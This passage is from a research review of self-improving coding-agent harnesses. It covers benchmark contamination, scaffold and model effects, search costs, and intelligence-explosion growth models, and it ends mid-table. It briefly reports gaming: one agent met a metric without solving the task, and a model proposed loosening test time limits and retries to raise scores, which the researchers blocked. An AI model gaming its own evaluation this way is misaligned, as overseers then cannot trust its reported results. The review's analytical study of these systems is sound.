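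*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws each batch of search tasks from five benchmarks in different fields, so an edit has to work for all of them. It then evaluates on held-out tasks and five other benchmarks. This makes it harder for a search to succeed by exploiting the quirks of one test set.

A wider set of tests also gives some protection against gaming. Zhang and colleagues saw one agent satisfy a metric without solving the underlying problem.

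### Contamination and faulty tests in SWE-bench

Contamination means that a base model's training data included benchmark tasks or their solutions. It happens before a run begins, so it is separate from overfitting by the search.

For its February 2026 announcement, OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%), about a sixth of the whole benchmark. The most common fault was tests that required one specific implementation. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentions that name. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

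OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, the models reproduced detailed parts of the fix from memory. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact change when given only the task's identifier. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix.

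Other researchers have found signs of the same problem. Liang and colleagues reported in 2025 that models could recall file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench, compared with up to 53% for files from elsewhere, according to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026). When *BenchChecker* (2026) removed tasks it identified as contaminated, the scores of the ten best entries on the Verified leaderboard fell by up to 11.8% of their original value. On tasks that would take a person one to four hours, every entry's score fell by more than 20%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which tracks model scores, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

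Contamination affects an improvement curve less than it affects a single score. The base model is frozen, so the first and last agents in a run have memorized the same fixes, and much of the advantage cancels out of the difference between their scores. It doesn't cancel completely, because a model that has memorized a fix still has to find the file and make the edit correctly, and a better scaffold makes both easier. Some of the gain on SWE-bench Verified could therefore come from applying memorized fixes more reliably, which wouldn't help with new code. The DGM's success on Polyglot suggests that this was not the main source of its gain, since models are less likely to have trained on that benchmark.

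Contamination can also hide a real improvement. If a model has memorized enough to solve a task with basic tools, better tools can't raise its score on that task. This makes SWE-bench Verified a poor transfer test for recent models, and it may be one reason the DGM and HGM showed little improvement there with DeepSeek.

Faulty tests can limit how high an agent's scores rise. If no agent could fairly pass the 82 faulty Verified tasks, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and a curve that flattened near there would reflect the benchmark's limit rather than the agent's. The scores on SWE-bench Pro are harder to explain. According to the later audit, about 30% of its tasks are broken, which would mean 18 in a typical set of 60. HGM's agents solved 53 of their 60 on average, so if 18 were broken, they would have had to pass at least 11 of those. Either Ren and colleagues' subset has a smaller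 share of broken tasks than the full benchmark, or some faults don't stop an agent from passing and may even let wrong solutions through.

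## What a frozen base model allows and limits

An agent's score depends on both its base model and its scaffold, but self-modification changes only the scaffold. To separate their effects, researchers can swap the same new model into both the starting agent and the evolved agent, then measure how much of the gain remains.

### The same scaffold with another model

Zhang and colleagues did this with the best agent from each DGM run, and Liu and colleagues with the agent MGM produced on SWE-bench Verified. The table gives scores in percent and gains in percentage points. An asterisk marks the model used for the tests during the search.

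| Agent and benchmark | Base model | Starting agent | Evolved agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet* | 20.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 | 10.0 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 | 40.5 |
| DGM, Polyglot | o3-mini* | 14.2 | 30.7 | 16.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 | 1.3 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 | 1.2 |
| MGM, SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* | 68.3 | 78.3 | 10.0 |
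| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0 | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0 | 75.0 | 30.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from both sets of DGM swaps that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results support this, since even the smaller gain, with o3-mini, is 2.2 standard errors. The Polyglot results don't support it, because with each Claude model the evolved agent solved only three more of the 225 tasks than the starting agent, which is well within the noise. Much larger gains were possible, since both models still failed more than 60% of the tasks.

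One possible reason is that the Polyglot edits were based on o3-mini's failures and fixed problems that the Claude models didn't have. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those edits but hardly benefited from them. It also scored 32.0% in the starting agent, slightly more than o3-mini scored in the evolved one, so changing the model raised the Polyglot score as much as 80 iterations of self-modification did.

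MGM's scaffold helped the two DeepSeek models more than it helped the model used in its search. The same was true of HGM's scaffold, which added 5.0 points with Qwen, 10.0 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 25.0 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues let the Qwen model reason at length before answering but turned that mode off for the DeepSeek models. A more careful workflow might make up for some of the missing reasoning.

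A poor scaffold can also hide a model's advantage over a weaker one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better on SWE-bench than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the DGM's starting agent, but did 9.5 points better in the evolved agent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 5.0 points below the smaller V4-Flash in the starting agent and 8.3 points above it in MGM's agent. Chance could explain any one of these differences, but the pattern is plausible because a model that keeps failing to edit files can't show much skill at repairing software.

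The agent that MGM evolved on Polyglot solved 210 of the 225 tasks (93.3%) with the Qwen model used in the search and 218 (96.9%) with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the highest score Liu and colleagues report. They present the second score as evidence that the scaffold's improvements carry over to a stronger model, but they give no score for the starting agent with that model. The scaffold deserves most of the credit if the starting agent would have scored 45%, as it did on SWE-bench Verified, but little if it would have scored 90%.

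Ren and colleagues swapped scaffolds between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Plus. ELITE's DeepSeek scaffold beat those of the DGM and HGM on all three benchmarks when run with Qwen, and its Qwen scaffold ranked first or second on each when run with DeepSeek. These rankings suggest that ELITE's changes suit more than one model, but they don't show how much of each original gain remained after the swap.

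### Model progress against scaffold progress

The DGM's bare starting agent scored 20.0% on SWE-bench Verified with a model from 2024. In the ELITE experiments, a similar bare agent scored 64.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 48.0% with Qwen-3.7-Plus, both from 2026. If the agents and tasks were the same, newer models alone would have added 28 to 44 points, compared with the 30 points the DGM gained by rewriting its scaffold. The bare agent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash also outscored the DGM's best agent, which reached 50.0%.

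The agents are close but probably not identical. Ren and colleagues describe theirs as the DGM's starting scaffold, and it has the same two tools. But the prompts seem to differ. Both set out the task, and the ELITE prompt also includes instructions to keep changes small, run targeted tests and make sure the patch isn't empty before finishing. That last instruction resembles the first of the six changes that led to the DGM's best agent, so the ELITE agent started with a little of what the DGM reached only through search.

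The 64.0% also comes from 50 Django and Sphinx tasks in the DGM's own subset, while the DGM's scores cover a larger set. Newer models may have seen more of the fixes in training, too. Still, the 44-point gap is about five standard errors, and neither a few lines of prompt nor a slightly different set of tasks is likely to explain most of it.

Newer or larger models don't always do better in these loops. Liu and colleagues repeated their SWE-bench experiment with Qwen3-Coder-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model that specialises in coding. The starting agent scored 33.3%, and MGM raised it to 41.7%. With the smaller Qwen3.6 model, the score rose from 68.3% to 78.3%. Liu and colleagues argue that self-improvement depends on diagnosing failures as well as writing code, and that the coding model reasons less well.

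In tasks solved, however, the two gains are almost equal: five out of 60 with the coding model and six with Qwen3.6. Most of the difference in the final scores existed before the search began. Their argument is stronger if one counts only the tasks left to solve, since MGM solved an eighth of them with the coding model and nearly a third with Qwen3.6. But Qwen3.6 also leads by 21.5 points on LiveCodeBench, so it isn't clear whether reasoning or coding skill made the difference.

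### A scaffold that got in the model's way

SICA hardly improved in its test on reasoning tasks. On its own, o3-mini with high reasoning effort averaged 83% on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, while the agent system containing it averaged 76%. The agent's edits added a symbolic calculator, a geometry specialist and several components for checking or structuring the mathematics. Robeyns and colleagues describe the result as saturation, because the models already performed well alone.

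A scaffold that simply passed each question to o3-mini and returned its answer should have scored about 83%, provided it used the same reasoning effort. The search therefore missed roughly seven points that were available without a better model, so the flat curve doesn't mark the limit of the weights. The search kept adding parts when removing them might have worked better. Robeyns and colleagues hope that future work will train models jointly with the agent software around them, so that the two stop interfering with each other.

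### Why gains on a bounded score must shrink

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, give a general argument about agents that repeatedly revise their work. Suppose a quality score runs from 0 to 1, the work starts at V₀, and round t raises the expected score by at least a positive amount ηₜ. After T rounds, the expected score is at least the starting score plus all the gains. Since no score can exceed 1,

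η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T ≤ 1 − V₀

However many rounds there are, the gains can add up to at most 1 − V₀, where V₀ is the agent's starting score. So at most (1 − V₀)/c rounds can have gains of c or more. An agent that starts at 20%, for example, can gain a full percentage point at most 80 times. This is true for any positive c, however small, so the gains must tend to zero.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues call this "strict diminishing returns", but the proof shows only that gains must eventually shrink. They can grow for a long time first. The invented compounding agent from the first section went from 20% to 50% with gains of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points. It could then gain 12, 14 and 16 points, reaching 92%, before the limit forced a smaller gain. The theorem is compatible with compounding throughout every published run.

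It also has nothing to do with frozen models in particular, since it applies equally to a student's exam marks. To connect it with weights, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues make two assumptions:

- **Expandable reach.** Rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of results that the agent is able to produce, even though the weights stay the same.
- **A ceiling set by the weights.** No scaffold that the model can construct will produce a result better than some value V*, which depends on the weights.

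They compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. Better tools let the same hands do more but don't make them more skilful. Their example of expandable reach is an agent that writes a script for isolating tests and reuses it in later rounds to check patches it couldn't check before.

These assumptions imply that a frozen model levels off at V* or below, and that going higher requires new weights or a new architecture. The agent's abilities can still grow before then, as the DGM's did when it gained 30 points without any training. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that AI companies' safety frameworks mostly schedule new assessments around training events. An agent that rewrote its own tools between assessments could become considerably more capable without triggering a new one.

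They checked the algebra with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but this doesn't show that the assumptions are true. Assuming a ceiling adds little on a benchmark with a maximum score, where some ceiling must exist and could be 100%. The assumption matters more for a measure with no maximum, such as the length of the tasks an agent can complete. It implies that a frozen model would level off even there, whereas a system whose weights also improved might not.

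### Adding more agents

The DGM's best agent makes several attempts at a task and picks one, so it matters whether extra attempts can get past the ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that choosing the best answer from several agents reaches the best single agent's ceiling and no higher. Their result concerns one quality score for one piece of work, so it doesn't carry over directly to a benchmark of many tasks. If one agent can solve only the first half of the tasks and another only the second half, choosing the right answer each time solves them all, but this requires a way to recognise the right answer.

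A majority vote needs no judge, but it works only on tasks that fewer than half the agents fail. In an experiment with 30 agents from one model family, a majority failed 23 of 55 tasks. In every round, there was at least one task that all 30 failed. Repeated runs of the same weights evidently produce many of the same mistakes, though agents built on models from different companies might do better.

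### What repeated revision looks like in practice

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave an existing coding agent four rounds to fix each of 55 GitHub issues. They used a stronger model (Claude Sonnet) and a weaker one (Claude Haiku 4.5), with three kinds of feedback between rounds and five repeats of each combination, for 1,650 runs in all. The agent revised its solutions but not its own scaffold, so the experiment tests whether gains from revision level off when the tools don't change.

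They scored each solution by the share of tests it passed and tracked the best score so far. With Haiku, the average best score rose 9.7 points in the second round, 3.6 in the third and 3.3 in the fourth. With Sonnet, it rose 15.6, 6.8 and 2.9 points. The choice of model mattered far more than anything else they varied. Sonnet solved 85–89% of the tasks and Haiku 44–49%, where solving a task meant passing at least 60% of its tests. The kind of feedback made no detectable difference, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect.

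The gains shrink as the theorem predicts, but they could shrink this way without any ceiling. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving any unsolved task in each round. Out of 100 tasks, it would solve 30, then 21, then about 15, even though it never became worse at revising. The average includes tasks the agent has already solved, which add no further gains. The remaining tasks are also likely to be harder. The loop stopped working on a task once the agent passed it, so nobody knows what further rounds would have done.

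Of 275 attempts, the number that could still improve fell from 194 to 158 with Haiku and from 113 to 49 with Sonnet between the first revision and the last. If those counts cover the same runs as the average gains, a rough estimate is that the gain per attempt that could still improve fell by a little under 60% with both models, so the shrinking pool doesn't fully explain the decline in average gains. The rest could come from harder tasks, a limit on what the agent can achieve, or both.

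A second data set covers 401 sessions in which programmers at the researchers' company worked with AI. Unlike the first, it records real work rather than tasks chosen to suit a benchmark, but it measures how much code changed, not how good the code was. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the number of lines added and deleted fell from commit to commit.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found the same pattern in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools. On average, each commit was about 0.86 times the size of the one before, compared with 0.77 in the AI sessions. Programmers usually make the large changes first and then polish, so shrinking commits are very little evidence that the person or AI system writing the code is running out of useful changes.

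### The proposed experiment

To separate these explanations, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that they have not run. It keeps one model fixed and gives it four scaffolds in turn:

1. The agent has no tools.
2. It can run tests.
3. It can also search the code.
4. It can also write new tools during a run and keep them for later rounds.

Every agent would attempt the same tasks and complete every round, even after a success. The researchers would record the gain per round and the coverage, which is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in many attempts. Coverage is a proxy for the set of results the agent can reach. An ordinary score can rise because the agent solves the same tasks more reliably, but coverage with enough attempts should rise only if the agent can solve tasks it could not solve before.

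If scaffolds extend a frozen model's reach, coverage should level off at a higher value with each of the first three scaffolds. Only the agent that writes its own tools should be able to raise that level during a run. If coverage is the same with all four, the hypothesis is wrong, at least for these scaffolds. It is also wrong if gains decline in the human pattern with every scaffold.

A cheaper version could use existing agents. Researchers could give the DGM's starting agent 50 attempts at each task and check whether it ever solves the ones that only the evolved agent solved in the original run. If it does, self-modification mostly made the model more reliable. Some of the DGM's gain is probably improved reliability, because the best agent makes several attempts at a task, which gives the same model more chances to solve it. If the starting agent keeps failing, the new tools have enabled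 the model to solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

### How far away the ceiling might be

A frozen base model may impose a ceiling that is too distant to matter for a forecast. Every score an agent has truly achieved is a lower bound on what its weights allow, and none of these experiments provides an upper bound. On Polyglot with Qwen3.6, HGM finished at 77.9%, but MGM reached 93.2% with the same weights and the same number of tests, so HGM's final score was not the model's limit.

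The original DGM run shows signs of a nearer limit. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its best agent solved almost the same share of SWE-bench tasks as OpenHands, which people designed. Switching the DGM agent to Claude 3.7 Sonnet then raised its score by 9.5 points without further edits to the scaffold. The two design processes may have stopped at the same level because they reached the limit of the model. But they used many of the same known techniques, so they may also have missed the same improvements.

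The ceiling depends on the computing budget as well as the model's weights. As Zhang and colleagues note, an agent written in Python can in principle carry out any computation. With unlimited time, even a weak model could write a program that tries every possible patch until one passes the available tests. This would be useless in practice, and the patch might still fail the hidden tests. V* therefore has no single practical value until someone specifies how much compute the agent may use on each task.

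When an agent's scores stop improving, the cause could be the model's weights, the search, the spending limit or the benchmark. Changing one at a time helps identify the cause. If a stronger model immediately does better in the same scaffold, the old model was at least part of the limit. If another search gets further with the same model and budget, the first search had stopped too early.

Letting an agent change its weights would remove the fixed ceiling, but it wouldn't guarantee faster progress. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that a system can't escape diminishing returns unless the range of what it can reach grows, but that this growth alone isn't enough. If each round of training raised the ceiling by half as much as the last, the system would still level off. Benchmarks would also still have a maximum score, so researchers would need harder tasks or an open-ended measure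 to detect growth beyond it.

New weights would also change how much the agent's existing scaffold helped. The DGM's Polyglot improvements barely helped either Claude model, while its SWE-bench improvements helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet more, and o3-mini much less, than the model they were developed with. A system that retrained its model would therefore have to keep testing its old tools and discard the ones that no longer helped.

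Zhang and colleagues suggest letting a future system rewrite its own training script, which they left out because training a large model takes so much computation. Improving a model's training also requires different skills from replacing a clumsy file editor, which takes ordinary programming. The system would have to decide which data and methods to try, run experiments and interpret uncertain results, and runs with a frozen model barely test those abilities.

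## What each gain costs in money, time and compute

If gains compound, an improved agent should gain more from the next dollar, hour or test than the original agent would have. A curve plotted against iterations can't show this, because one iteration may cost ten cents and another several hundred dollars.

### Where the money goes

In each iteration a model proposes a change, the agent makes it, and the new agent takes the tests. The first two steps happen once per new agent, but testing happens once per task. As Ren and colleagues point out, testing M new agents on N tasks takes M × N attempts. The whole run therefore costs roughly

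M × (p + e + N × t)

where p is the price of a proposal, e the price of an edit and t the price of one attempt at one task.

In a search on Polyglot, *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) reports that an edit cost about 12 cents and a test on 50 tasks cost $6.00, or 12 cents per task. The similar prices are unsurprising because both are coding jobs, although different models did them. But each new agent needs one edit and 50 test attempts, so testing it costs about 50 times as much as editing it.

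The original DGM run shows the same pattern at a much higher cost. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it cost about $22,000 and took two weeks. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, or $5.80 per task, so testing the 41 working agents cost about $14,000. That is about two-thirds of the total, without counting the first ten tasks for the broken agents or the extra 140 tasks for the best ones, which cost about $820 per agent. Testing in stages saved money, since giving all 41 agents the full 200 tasks would have cost about $48,000.

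In Ren and colleagues' experiments with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ELITE spent about 10 cents per attempted modification, while the DGM, starting from the same agent, spent about $1.80. ELITE runs no benchmark tests during its search, so if the edits themselves cost about the same in both systems, tests made up roughly 94% of the DGM's spending.

### Dollars per percentage point

The table shows each run's cost divided by its gain. The SWE-bench Pro rows come from Ren and colleagues' experiments, and the SIFT rows come from Fu and colleagues, whose system is called SIFT.

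| System | Model taking the tests | Benchmark | Cost | Time | Gain (points) | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, original run | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | $22,000 | 2 weeks | 30.0 | $730 |
| SICA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini | SWE-bench Verified | $7,000 | – | 34 | $210 |
| DGM | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Pro | $45 | 43 hours | 26.7 | $1.69 |
| HGM | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Pro | $30 | 16 hours | 28.3 | $1.06 |
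| ELITE | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Pro | $8 | 5 hours | 25.6 | $0.31 |
| DGM | Qwen-3.7-Plus | SWE-bench Pro | $125 | 48 hours | 16.7 | $7.49 |
| HGM | Qwen-3.7-Plus | SWE-bench Pro | $90 | 20 hours | 15.0 | $6.00 |
| ELITE | Qwen-3.7-Plus | SWE-bench Pro | $20 | 7 hours | 12.3 | $1.63 |
| SIFT | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Polyglot | $34 | 7 hours | 11.1 | $3.09 |
| SIFT | o3-mini | Polyglot | $87 | 2 hours | 20.9 | $4.15 |

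For the last row, Fu and colleagues also report $150 for 30 steps instead of $87 for 20, which would make the cost about $7 per point.

Comparisons between benchmarks are rough at best. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of running 60 SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $350 and 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini at $5, a seventyfold difference unrelated to how well the search works. The runs' starting scores also ranged from 14% to 60%, and a point is probably easier to gain at 20% than at 80%.

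The table understates SICA's cost per point because Robeyns and colleagues spent their $7,000 testing on four benchmarks, and the table includes the gain on only one. The average gain across all four was 13.5 points, or about $520 per point.

The ranking also depends on which gains are counted. With DeepSeek, ELITE's improvement on SWE-bench Verified, which its search did not use, cost about 86 cents per point. HGM's cost about $23 per point, and the DGM cost $45 without improving on that benchmark.

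Wang and colleagues measured CPU-hours instead of dollars, counting the time that processors were allocated to a search. For 800 tests on SWE-bench Verified, HGM needed 517 CPU-hours and the DGM needed 1,231, or 2.38 times as many. On Polyglot, HGM needed 347, SICA 572 and the DGM 2,385. HGM starts a new edit or test as soon as a processor is free, so much of the saving probably comes from less waiting, which barely reduces the cost of model calls. In Ren and colleagues' DeepSeek runs, HGM took 64% less time than the DGM but cost only a third less.

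Even the times depend on how much work each method could do in parallel. HGM had 20 parallel workers, the DGM had one for edits and up to eight for tests, and ELITE could make seven edits at once. Ren and colleagues, who chose these settings, describe them as search budgets specific to each method, not matched amounts of compute.

### Why later runs cost less

The original run of the DGM cost about $22,000, and a later run with DeepSeek cost $45, nearly 500 times less. The agents' earlier discoveries did not contribute to this saving, because the later run started again from a bare agent.

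Part of the drop from $22,000 came from a shorter search. The DeepSeek run used 810 tests, which would have cost about $4,700 at the original price per test, so the shorter search accounts for a factor of almost five. The remaining factor of about 100 came mainly from a cheaper model, even though SWE-bench Pro tasks tend to be longer. The choice of model still greatly affects cost in 2026. The DGM used fewer tokens with Qwen-3.7-Plus than with DeepSeek, but cost nearly three times as much.

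Better search methods saved less. With DeepSeek, HGM cost two-thirds as much as the DGM, and ELITE cost less than a fifth as much. ELITE cut token use by far more, from 2.9 billion to 80 million, but its tokens cost six or seven times as much on average. One likely reason is that a test run repeatedly sends the model the same growing conversation, and providers often charge much less for repeated text.

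Points per dollar rise at a sharply accelerating rate across these papers, almost entirely because companies trained cheaper models and researchers designed better searches, not because agents improved themselves. The clearest saving that agents made for themselves was in SICA, whose selection rule rewards low cost. Its first five agents averaged $2.12 per benchmark problem and its last five averaged $1.88, a drop of 11%.

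### Model judgements in place of tests

Fu and colleagues tried to make the search less dependent on test results. In SIFT, a language model reads the source code of two agents and predicts which will perform better, without seeing any benchmark tasks or results. SIFT compares each new agent with up to ten of the strongest agents in the archive. At 4.4 cents per comparison, this costs at most 44 cents per agent, compared with $6.00 for a 50-task test.

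The judge's choices can be inconsistent, so SIFT combines them using a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning wins and losses into a ranking. The model gives each agent a strength θ, and agent i beats agent j with probability

θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

When SIFT picks a parent, it favours agents that rank high on both strength and test score and have seldom been parents. An untested agent temporarily takes its parent's score, so the search can build on it before its results arrive.

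Using o3-mini for the tests, SIFT raised the full Polyglot score from 14.2% to 35.1%, compared with the DGM's 30.7% after 80 iterations. Three more SIFT runs ended between 32.0% and 35.6%. A version without a judge reached 29.8%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the judge. Most of the time saved came from running edits and tests in parallel. An earlier abstract of this work, *Self-Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, reports a gain of over 11% with GPT-5 mini on part of SWE-bench Verified for $25.

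Tests still accounted for most of the cost. In the $87 run, the judge cost $16 and the edits about $2, leaving roughly $69 for tests.

The judge was more useful for choosing the final agent. In a search on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the top scorer solved 19 of the 50 search tasks. Over three tests on the full benchmark, it averaged 25.0 of 89 tasks, one fewer than the starting agent. The judge's top choice solved 18 of the search tasks but averaged 32.7 on the full benchmark. The judge had detected from the code alone that the top scorer's main new feature, a routine for checking solutions, was switched off by default.

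This result comes from one search, but it suggests a real advantage over picking the highest noisy score. It is less clearly self-improvement, because the judge (GPT-5.4) was a stronger model than the models being tested. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, SIFT's Polyglot score was 31.6%, only four tasks better than with no judge. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their strongest setup is not purely self-judged improvement.

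### The price of the next point

An average also doesn't show how the cost changes during a run. The next table spreads the DGM's cost evenly over its iterations and bases SICA's on each agent's reported cost per problem. It spreads ELITE's cost over the seven generations in which ELITE produced new agents.

| Run | Early gain | Cost per point | Later gain | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
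| DGM, SWE-bench Verified | 20.5 points by iteration 24 | $320 | 9.5 points by iteration 80 | $1,600 |
| SICA, SWE-bench Verified | 21 points by iteration 4 | $90 | 15 points by iteration 14 | $290 |
| ELITE, DeepSeek, SWE-bench Pro | 21.7 points by generation 2 | $0.05 | 5.0 points by generation 10 | $1.40 |

The cost of each point gained rose about threefold in SICA, fivefold in the DGM and more than twentyfold in ELITE. These are rough estimates from single runs, and ELITE's later gain is only three tasks. The DGM figure is probably an underestimate, because better agents take more tests and cost more to run.

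HGM also needed more tests for each point it gained when Wang and colleagues ran a larger search. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, it gained 16.7 points from 800 tests, or about 48 tests per point. On all 500 tasks, it gained 8.2 points from 8,000 tests, or nearly 1,000 tests per point. Diminishing returns don't explain all of this difference, because the larger search started from a higher score and luck probably inflated the smaller search's result more.

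A rising cost per point doesn't rule out compounding, just as a flattening curve doesn't, because the same late gains might have cost even more with the original agent. In the closest comparison, the full DGM gained 11 more points than the version with a fixed improver and cost $12,000 more, or about $1,100 for each extra point. The fixed-improver version wasn't run with that extra money, so it might have gained the same points for less.

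### Other ways to spend the money

A simple hand-built agent can come close to an evolved one without any search. HGM's 8,000-test search produced an agent that solved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 mini. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hand-written mini-SWE-agent solved 59.8% of the same 500 tasks with the same model, at a cost of 4 cents per task. Mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of code, and its only tool is a shell. HGM's lead is eight tasks, which is small enough to be due to chance, and HGM also used those tasks to choose its agent.

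Xia and colleagues' own system, Live-SWE-agent, starts from mini-SWE-agent and makes new tools while working on a task. After each step, the model receives a short prompt to consider whether creating or changing a tool would help. Each tool is a script, such as one that searches code and shows the lines around each match, or one that turns a library's binary catalogue records into readable text. The system discards its tools after each task, so gains can't accumulate, but it also avoids the cost of a search beforehand.

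| Model | mini-SWE-agent (%) | Cost per task | Live-SWE-agent (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8 | $0.04 | 63.0 | $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0 | $0.28 | 68.4 | $0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6 | $0.56 | 75.4 | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | $0.46 | 77.4 | $0.48 |

Live-SWE-agent improved the score with all four models for at most 12 cents more per task. Each gain is only about one or two standard errors, but the effect is probably real because all four models improved. The benefit depended heavily on the model when Xia and colleagues tested more models on a random 50 of the same tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score rose from 62% to 76%, while the much weaker GPT-5 Nano's fell from 44% to 14% because it often got stuck in a loop. A capable model can evidently make many useful tools when it needs them, which weakens the case for paying to discover them in advance.

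Switching models brought larger gains than making tools. Replacing GPT-5 mini with Gemini 3 Pro in mini-SWE-agent added 14.4 points for an extra 42 cents per task. A search is paid for once, but a more expensive model costs more on every task, so the better choice depends on how many tasks the agent will do. The DGM's $22,000 would cover the extra 42 cents for about 52,000 tasks.

A third alternative is repeated sampling, which gives the original agent several attempts at each task. This comparison matters because the DGM's best agent itself makes up to three attempts. Suppose the starting agent has a 20% chance on every task, and something always recognises a correct solution. Three attempts would then solve

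1 − 0.8³ = 49%

of the tasks, almost the same as the DGM's final 50%. The real figure would be lower, because the agent fails some tasks every time and no judge is perfect. But two extra attempts at all 200 tasks would have cost only about $2,300, a tenth of the cost of the run. Zhang and colleagues did not include this comparison.

### What the totals leave out

The published costs are mostly for searches that worked. When Wang and colleagues reran SICA on SWE-bench Verified, it kept exceeding the model's input limit after 360 of its 800 tests, and those tests still cost money. Robeyns and colleagues found that a poor early idea, such as caching open files, often led to more poor ideas, each of which needed a long edit and an even more expensive round of tests. If one search in three failed, the cost per success would be 50% higher than the cost of a single run.

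The cost figures also leave out human work. Zhang and colleagues argue that the DGM may be cheaper than employing the experts who build leading coding agents. That is possible, but they don't put a price on those experts' time or their own work designing the DGM. For anyone choosing an agent today, much of that human cost has already been paid. The open-source OpenHands already matched the DGM's best agent, so a new user could have had that performance without paying for a search.

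An evolved agent may also cost more to use. Zhang and colleagues say their higher-scoring agents generally cost more per task than the starting agent, though they don't say how much more. Selecting only on score does nothing to prevent this. In Fu and colleagues' Polyglot runs, the model that diagnosed failures sometimes proposed longer time limits or more retries in the test software, which could raise scores by spending more on each task. The researchers blocked those changes, but an agent can still make extra attempts within its own code.

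ELITE's $8 pays for the search but not for testing whether it worked. With DeepSeek, HGM and the DGM cost 4 to 6 cents per test in total. At that rate, scoring the final agent on 60 tasks would add about $2 to $3. Drawing an improvement curve requires testing a new version in each of the ten generations, which would add about $22 to $33, three or four times the cost of the search.

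## Estimating returns to research effort from these runs

Economists who study whether AI progress could drive further AI progress often reduce the question to one number, the returns to research effort, or r. It is the number of times a technology's level doubles when the total research behind it doubles. If AI supplies the research, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1. A run of a self-improving agent involves both effort and progress, so it might look like an easy way to measure r.

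### The growth model

Most of this work uses a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much growth speeds up when effort increases. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate of A if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and effort is constant, the growth rate halves each time A doubles.

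If AI does all the research and E rises in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). E could rise this way if A measures software efficiency, since doubling efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 41%, so the next doubling takes less time. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, each doubling cuts the growth rate by 29%. The growth rate stays constant when λ equals β, which means r = λ/β is 1.

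Researchers can estimate r from the period when people did the research. If a technology grew at a steady rate, growing effort must have just offset growing difficulty, and r is the technology's growth rate divided by the growth rate of effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI software becomes 2.51 times as efficient each year, while research staff at the leading companies grows 2.36-fold. The continuous growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07.

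An r above 1 does not determine how fast progress would accelerate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages estimates from three fields of AI, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, provided nothing else slowed it.

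That λ is surprisingly high, since the usual versions of the model cap it at 1. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. If λ were 1 and r were still 1.39, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months.

### Published estimates and their ranges

Tadepalli compares several estimates of r for software, including work by Eth and Davidson for the research group Forethought, a later estimate by Davidson and Houlden, and one for computer chess by Erdil and colleagues. Two more come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill (2025) of Epoch AI.

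| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | – | 1 to 4 |
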